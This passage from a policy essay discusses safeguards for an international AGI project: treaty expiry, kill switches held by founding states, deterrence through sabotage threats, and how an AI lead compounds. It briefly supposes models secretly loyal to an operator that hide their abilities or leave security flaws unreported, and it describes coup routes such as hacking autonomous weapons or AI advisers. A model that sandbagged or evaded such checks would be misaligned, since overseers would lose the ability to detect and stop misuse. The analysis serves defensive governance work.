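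If the project publishes its model specification, anyone can spot a clause that lets the director change future models without anyone else's approval. Customers and foreign governments can also compare the AI's behaviour with it. But publication doesn't reveal a secret loyalty, and the project might keep a different specification for its internal models. The treaty could require auditors to certify which specification each model was trained on, including internal ones. If the project were stronger than the outsiders checking it, the published text would at most help people recognise that its leaders had broken their word.

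**Citizens' assemblies.** In 2024, when fake investment advertisements flooded Taiwan, the government used a text-message lottery to recruit a representative group of 447 citizens to discuss what platforms should do. Stanger reports that support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points once people weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government wrote rules reflecting the citizens' concerns.

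An assembly like this could discuss what the specification should say and which uses the project should never allow. It could also include people from outside the coalition. In a group of 447 drawn at random from the whole world, about 40 would come from the nine founding countries, including about 19 from the United States. Such an assembly can only advise, though. Taiwan's succeeded because an elected government wanted its advice, and a project that needed nobody's support could stop consulting the assembly.

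**Guarantees to non-members.** Forethought's draft promises non-members in good standing profits, models, respect for their sovereignty and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The members would decide by vote who is in good standing, so a country that lost its benefits could appeal only to the members that had taken them away. An arbitration panel with judges from non-member countries would be fairer.

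Outsiders couldn't punish a stronger project for breaking its promises, so they are safer with things they already hold, such as money paid in advance, medicines and other technology they can produce themselves, and perhaps defensive AI. The project could hand these over in stages while it still needed the outsiders' cooperation. It would have to leave out anything that could help them build weapons or a rival AGI, which limits how independent this could make them.

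The treaty in Forethought's draft would expire, giving later governments a chance to correct mistakes. Forethought hopes that advanced AI will by then help them design something better. But a deadline alone may achieve little, because Forethought doesn't specify what happens if members fail to agree on permanent terms in time. If the old terms continue, the United States can keep its majority by refusing every alternative. If the treaty lapses, its limits on the director and the host state end too.

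A better default would suspend the project's right to train or deploy stronger models but keep the limits on misuse in force. Every government that wanted the project to continue would then have a reason to negotiate. Stanger proposes a similar default for small AI systems in public libraries, under which the systems would be retired after three years unless a local board voted to renew them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how easily members can give up such a chance. It took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of not renewing it in exchange for political commitments, several of which remain unfulfilled.

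Members of an AI project could avoid this by having the treaty expire every two or three years until AGI exists, with no option of permanent extension before then. They would renegotiate while the project still depended on their chips, money and staff. After an intelligence explosion, a director who no longer needed any of these could ignore the deadline and keep running the project.

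## Could outsiders still stop a rogue operator?

If a director ignores a vote, a court and a deadline, only a party strong enough to make him comply can stop him. That could be a member government, a state outside the project or another developer whose AI is nearly as good.

Outsiders can stop a rogue operator only if they notice what is happening, have some means of acting on it, and act before the project becomes too strong for those means to work. In the case of the director and the security chief, the five governments had armies, but they learned of the plot only when the AI stopped accepting the board's instructions. A small country with good spies might learn of such a plot much earlier but have no means of stopping it.

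From outside, a government can estimate the electricity a data centre uses, track the chips it buys and photograph the factories its contractors build, but it can't tell whom a model obeys. Outsiders are therefore most likely to catch a plot when the plotters start to need things outsiders can see, such as weapons. The longer the plotters take to get them, the more time outsiders have to respond.

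### An operator without an army

The director of an international project would command no troops. To take over a country, he would have to build an armed force, hack an existing one, or win over its commanders.

Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so a government would notice and stop it. AI could change this. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research and then physical work, raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and uses them to neutralise military and government leaders. The factories may have had a lawful purpose until that order. Forethought therefore wants governments to supervise factories based on what they could produce, whatever their owners say they are for.

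Hacking needs no factories, but it works only if armed forces already rely on autonomous weapons and the attacker can break into many of them at once. Forethought thinks such a mass break-in could be possible if AI from a single project designs most of the weapons in a hurry, because the weapons may then share software and therefore flaws. An international project with a monopoly could easily become the one whose AI designs weapons for all its members.

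Winning over commanders may require the least equipment. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers ask the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support in the armed forces and has already succeeded. The message serves the same purpose as a broadcast from a captured radio station, but each officer hears it from an adviser he trusts.

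To make this harder, Forethought suggests that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Alternatively, several people could have to approve any order for a large group of weapons to act together, and a court might be able to veto it. More speculatively, countries could ban firing autonomous weapons at their own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. Forethought also suggests giving the weapons a hard-coded remote off-switch that works regardless of what the AI has learned.

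Another rule is to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no supplier's hidden loyalty could affect enough weapons for a coup. Forethought adds that the suppliers must use AI from different projects, since a single project could otherwise corrupt all their designs. Members of an international monopoly couldn't follow this rule. They could keep some weapons that run on older models or have no AI, but these would probably perform worse, and in a war their generals would want to replace them.

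### Civilian AI that can attack

Bengio would forbid the labs in his network from seeking military or economic dominance, because that would start an arms race. But he also expects them to help member countries' security agencies put their defences to use.

An AI that can protect a computer network has to be able to find the network's weaknesses, and it can find them in other people's networks too. A ban on seeking dominance doesn't remove this ability. Keeping the labs' staff away from weapons would still help, and an attempt to obtain some would be a clear warning to the other labs.

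Civilian AI can already carry out attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a commercial developer's tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also refers to the first documented cyber-espionage campaign that AI ran largely on its own. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. These attacks are evidence that a civilian lab's AI can be harmful, but only weak evidence that a lab could stage a coup by hacking, because stealing data from companies is far easier than taking control of an army's weapons.

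Forethought proposes using the strongest AI for defence before anyone else gets access to it. The AI would fix security flaws in the systems of AI developers, armed forces and the bodies that oversee the developers. Several people would monitor the work in case someone exploited a flaw instead of fixing it. In an international project, members would have to let the project's AI search their military networks, which could give a rogue operator a list of weaknesses. To avoid this, members could run the model on their own computers and send nothing back, but a model secretly loyal to the operator might still leave a few flaws unreported.

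### Whether governments would leave the AI civilian

In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI, meanwhile, reached an agreement with the department.

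Anthropic could refuse, but the department could turn to a competitor. A project with a monopoly would be in a stronger position to refuse because the government would have no other supplier, but that would also make the government more tempted to seize it.

The American government can also control AI without using soldiers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, in June 2026 it directed a leading developer to apply for licences before releasing its most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. A similar order applied to an international project in the United States could lock out the other members' engineers and inspectors almost immediately.

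The US Atomic Energy Commission gradually lost control of the country's nuclear weapons to the military. A 1946 law created this civilian agency and gave it the country's nuclear plants and bombs, while the armed forces had the aircraft to deliver them. Neither could use the weapons alone. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Truman refused the military's request for custody of the bombs. In 1951, during the Korean War, he let the Air Force take nine of them. President Eisenhower transferred many more, and by 1967 the military held all the finished weapons.

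Technology contributed to the change. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which the commission could store separately. Later designs had the core sealed inside, so whoever held the bomb held a complete weapon. If a project keeps its AI away from the military, that separation might weaken in the same way, through a series of lawful emergency exceptions and a new model that is useful only if soldiers have direct access to it.

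Even the original arrangement would protect less against an AI project than it did against the commission. The commission could not use a bomb unless someone flew it to a target, whereas software can reach its target over a network. Separation from military command also does nothing to stop a host state, which already has an army.

Civilian leaders kept some control over nuclear weapons after the military took them over. From 1962, the United States fitted electronic locks to nuclear weapons in Europe so that the soldiers guarding them could not arm them without a code from higher up. Kill switches in data centres would similarly give some control to governments that don't have the hardware.

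### Kill switches in several hands

Forethought's outline would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to guard against an American seizure of the project. Half the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The outline does not specify how the switches would work or whether one founder could use them alone.

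One design is a stop command, a signal a founder sends to shut down the chips. But a host state could cut the cable before the signal arrived.

A better design would stop each chip after, say, a week unless it received a new code signed by enough founders. Cutting the cable would then stop the chips too, because no new code could get through. To keep them running, the host state would have to forge the signatures or alter the chips so that they no longer checked for the code. Forging a good digital signature is extremely difficult, but the host state has the chips and could assign its best engineers to altering them. A weekly code would also give a rogue operator up to a week of use after the founders refused to sign a new one. A daily code would cut this to a day, but an ordinary network failure could then shut down the project.

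The founders also have to decide how many of them it takes to stop the chips. Suppose that any one of the nine can do it, and that over some period each has an independent 10% chance of doing so wrongly, perhaps because of a false alarm or to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is then

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%

Requiring several founders to agree makes this less likely but also makes a real takeover harder to stop. The last column of the table assumes that in a real takeover each founder has only a 50% chance of acting, because the operator has deceived some and frightened others. All these figures are invented.

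| Founders needed for a shutdown | Wrongful shutdown | No shutdown in a real takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 9 | 23% | 2% |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 9% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 50% |

On these numbers, letting any three founders force a shutdown looks like a reasonable compromise. With expiring permission, the founders could do this by requiring seven signatures for each new code, since three refusals would leave only six. But the founders would not really be independent, because a rogue director would probably send them all the same reassuring report. A shutdown could therefore fail more often than the table indicates.

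The treaty could also let any one founder stop the chips for three days and require three founders to extend the stop. A false alarm would delay the project by three days, while a founder with real evidence would have time to convince two others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a similar arrangement for the technical staff, any of whom could briefly halt a training run.

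Founders may hesitate to shut down the project's AI, even when they are sure something is wrong, if their hospitals, banks and ministries run on it. A shutdown would hurt their own citizens, and a rogue operator could count on their hesitation. The project could reduce this problem by keeping research and public services in separate data centres, each with its own off switch. The founders could then stop the AI from improving itself without turning off a hospital's software.

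### What a switch can't reach

A kill switch stops chips but doesn't erase copies of the weights. A rogue operator who had copied the weights could run the model elsewhere, with far fewer chips than it took to train. The switches would therefore have to cover almost every large cluster in the world, or the founders would have to know where the clusters without switches were and have a way to stop them.

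The even split of the project's compute is less reassuring than it sounds, because the United States also has many commercial data centres outside the project. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute points out that the resources for building frontier AI, including the biggest data centres, are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. If the United States seized its half of the project's compute, the eight other founders would have the other half between them, an average of about 6% of the total each. They could also unlock the stored weights without American consent, because that takes only six founders. But an American government with a usable copy of the weights could run it in commercial data centres that had no foreign switches.

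The split may also be hard to achieve. If the US government did not let American companies build data centres abroad for the project, the other founders would have to either build their half without those companies or accept American data centres with switches and rely entirely on the locks.

### The balance of plants proposed in 1946

Governments considered where to put dangerous facilities once before. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, advised the US State Department on how to prevent a nuclear arms race. People usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who headed the committee it advised, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group of consultants who wrote it.

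The consultants concluded that neither a promise to outlaw atomic weapons nor a system of inspections would give adequate security. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work. It would control uranium and other raw materials, run the production plants and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, including most research, under licence.

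Any country hosting the authority's plants could seize them. The charter would therefore set out principles for distributing the plants and stockpiles to maintain a "strategic balance" between nations. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could still respond, alone or together.

This protection depended on other countries having plants and enough time to use them, not on a vote or a court. But the response described in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was for the United States to take over the facilities within its reach and prepare for atomic war. The balance was meant to prevent a surprise attack, and if it failed, the arms race would begin again.

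A balance of data centres is less safe than a balance of nuclear plants. A country that seized a nuclear plant would still have had to make the material and build the bombs, whereas a data centre may already contain a finished model that the country could use the same day. The other countries also can't be sure of having an equal model unless they already hold the weights. A balance of data centres is therefore most useful while the AI is still in development and whoever seized a site would need months to finish it.

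Under the consultants' plan for the transition, the authority would first have to gain control of raw materials, and the United States would share its secret knowledge in stages as the authority needed it. Some of the plants would stay in the United States throughout, so that it would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. An AI project could follow the same order by accounting for the world's advanced chips before sharing its most powerful models. Other countries would probably still have the same disadvantage of having to trust the leading country for the whole transition.

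The United States could offer this because it expected to lose its monopoly anyway. The consultants thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### The quarrel over the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment.

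Baruch sensibly wanted no veto over punishment, because a country that could veto its own punishment would have little to fear. But the Soviet Union expected America's allies to outvote it, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan, wanting instead to keep the veto and to ban and destroy existing weapons first. Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. Punishing a great power for a serious violation would have meant war, whatever the voting rules.

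Kill switches avoid part of this quarrel because the founders would already hold the means of stopping the project. Each could withhold its signature, with no need to vote for a punishment. But the distrust behind the quarrel would remain. The United States might refuse shared switches because a group of other countries could use them against it, a concern similar to the Soviet Union's in 1946.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

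States outside the project would have no switch. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that these states could still protect themselves by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

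A state would begin with espionage, to find out how far its rival had got. If alarmed, it might secretly spoil a training run, then openly attack the data centres or their power supply with computer viruses, and finally use missiles. If every government knows this, each should be deterred from trying to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals might also agree on shared off-switches, which would be much safer than missiles.

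Some people think that a single national project aiming for a monopoly would invite sabotage. A coalition's project could too, because a government that expects to be dominated may not care whether one democracy or nine are responsible. Foreign governments may fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their countries' survival. Governments with this fear might attack while everyone in the project was still obeying the rules. Deterrence is therefore a poor way to deal with a rogue operator, since outsiders may find it hard to tell one from an honest operator who is about to become very powerful.

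Some supporters of deterrence would build it into the international project. The project would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few remote sites. If a member misused its AI, the project would first cut off that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and eventually to computing power. Perhaps 30% of the members, acting together, could also switch off the project's hardware, and as a last resort a single country could attack the sites.

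The advantage of this arrangement is that capturing the project's management would not be enough. A rogue director would also have to win over more than 70% of the members, to stop the rest from using the switch, and then deter every country that had missiles. With nine members, the 30% needed to use the switch means three, the number that did fairly well in the earlier table. The drawback is that a few sites would hold nearly all the compute, so there would be much more to gain from seizing one. Missiles also protect only the countries that have them, and only until the project can defend itself against them.

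### The risk of starting a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on governments judging each other's projects correctly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a scenario in which a government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the government considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk a nuclear war. Deterrence makes this mistake more likely because it gives every developer a reason to hide its work.

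*Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence is unlikely to hold AI back for good. As chips and algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many places, they will eventually be able to advance without huge data centres, leaving outsiders less to watch and no single building to attack. Deterrence may still slow development for a while, which would be valuable if governments used the time to agree on something better.

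Some American experts want to deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. It calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. A detailed, largely classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement would warn adversaries.

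Each side would then have promised to act against the other. This might keep both cautious, but if a rival sabotaged a training run, the American government would be under pressure to retaliate, and the rival to show that it had meant its warning. Vague warnings are easier to back down from, but they make it harder for the other side to know where the limits are.

An international project could reduce the danger if a director has captured a data centre. The host state would then be as much a victim as the other members, and they could all agree in advance that stopping the data centre by force is not an attack on the host state. They could even plan the operation together. None of this would help if the host state were the rogue operator, because it would defend the site.

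### How quickly a lead can grow

Off-switches, spying and military force all become less useful to outsiders if the project's AI gets far enough ahead. Rival developers whose own AI is not too much weaker could help outsiders keep up by examining the project's models, repairing hacked systems and recognising deception.

Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months and that the best rivals are four months behind. The project is then twice as capable as they are. Its AI now begins to speed up the project's own research, so that its capability doubles every month while the rivals continue at the old pace. After six months the project has doubled six times and the rivals one and a half times. The lead has grown to

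2 × 2⁶ ÷ 2^1.5 ≈ 45 times

These figures illustrate how a lead compounds and are not a forecast. The table's last column shows how long the rivals would need, at their old pace, to match the level the project has already reached.

| Months since the project sped up | The project's lead | How far behind the rivals are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 4 months |
| 1 | 3.4 times | 7 months |
| 2 | 5.7 times | 10 months |
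| 3 | 9.5 times | 13 months |
| 6 | 45 times | 22 months |

The rivals fall another three months behind every month. If outsiders take two months to notice, two to agree on a response and two to carry it out, they face an opponent with a 45-fold lead. If they do all this in three weeks, the lead is still about threefold. Preparation, such as an agreed plan and switches already in place, therefore matters more than it would against an ordinary coup.

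It is much less clear what a 45-fold lead would allow the project to do. Capability has no natural unit. Researchers might measure it by the length of the tasks an AI can complete or the amount of work it can do, but neither translates directly into military power. Even if an AI were 45 times better at research, factories would still need time to build its weapons. However, outsiders might lose the ability to check the project's models for hidden loyalties well before the lead reached 45-fold.

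The calculation also assumes that only the project speeds up. If the rivals reach the same capability four months later and then speed up just as much, the lead grows to 16 times and stays there, because they are still four months behind and progress now brings four doublings in that time. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers it possible that a small American lead would compound into a much larger one. This depends on how long the leader is the only one to have sped up.

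### Whether AI is speeding up AI research enough

Shortening the doubling time from four months to one means making the whole research process four times as fast. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would become only twice as fast. AI that works ten times as fast as people would have to take over about 83% of the work to make research four times as fast. The remaining work includes waiting for experiments to run, which a project can't always shorten without more chips.

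Developers already use AI for much of their programming, but programming is only part of this work. So far, faster programming has not visibly let one developer pull ahead of the others in the way the example describes. The lead in Epoch AI's index changes often, although the index could miss a model that a company has not released. AI may still be speeding up research throughout the industry, which would leave the gaps between developers much the same.

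A monopoly would make that acceleration more dangerous, because it would remove the developers who are now only weeks or months behind. An international project could keep some of them from falling far behind by giving independent labs access to its new models. The delay before sharing each model would have to shrink as progress sped up. If capability doubled every four months, labs that received each model four months late would be half as capable as the project. If it doubled every month, the same delay would leave them a sixteenth as capable, and the project would have to share each model within a month to keep them at half.

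Sharing the weights that quickly would give thieves more places to steal them from. The founders could instead agree on a maximum rate of improvement for the project's AI and refuse to renew the chips' permission to run if the AI exceeded it. They would need their own tests of the models to detect this, because a director who wanted to continue could have the models hide their abilities.
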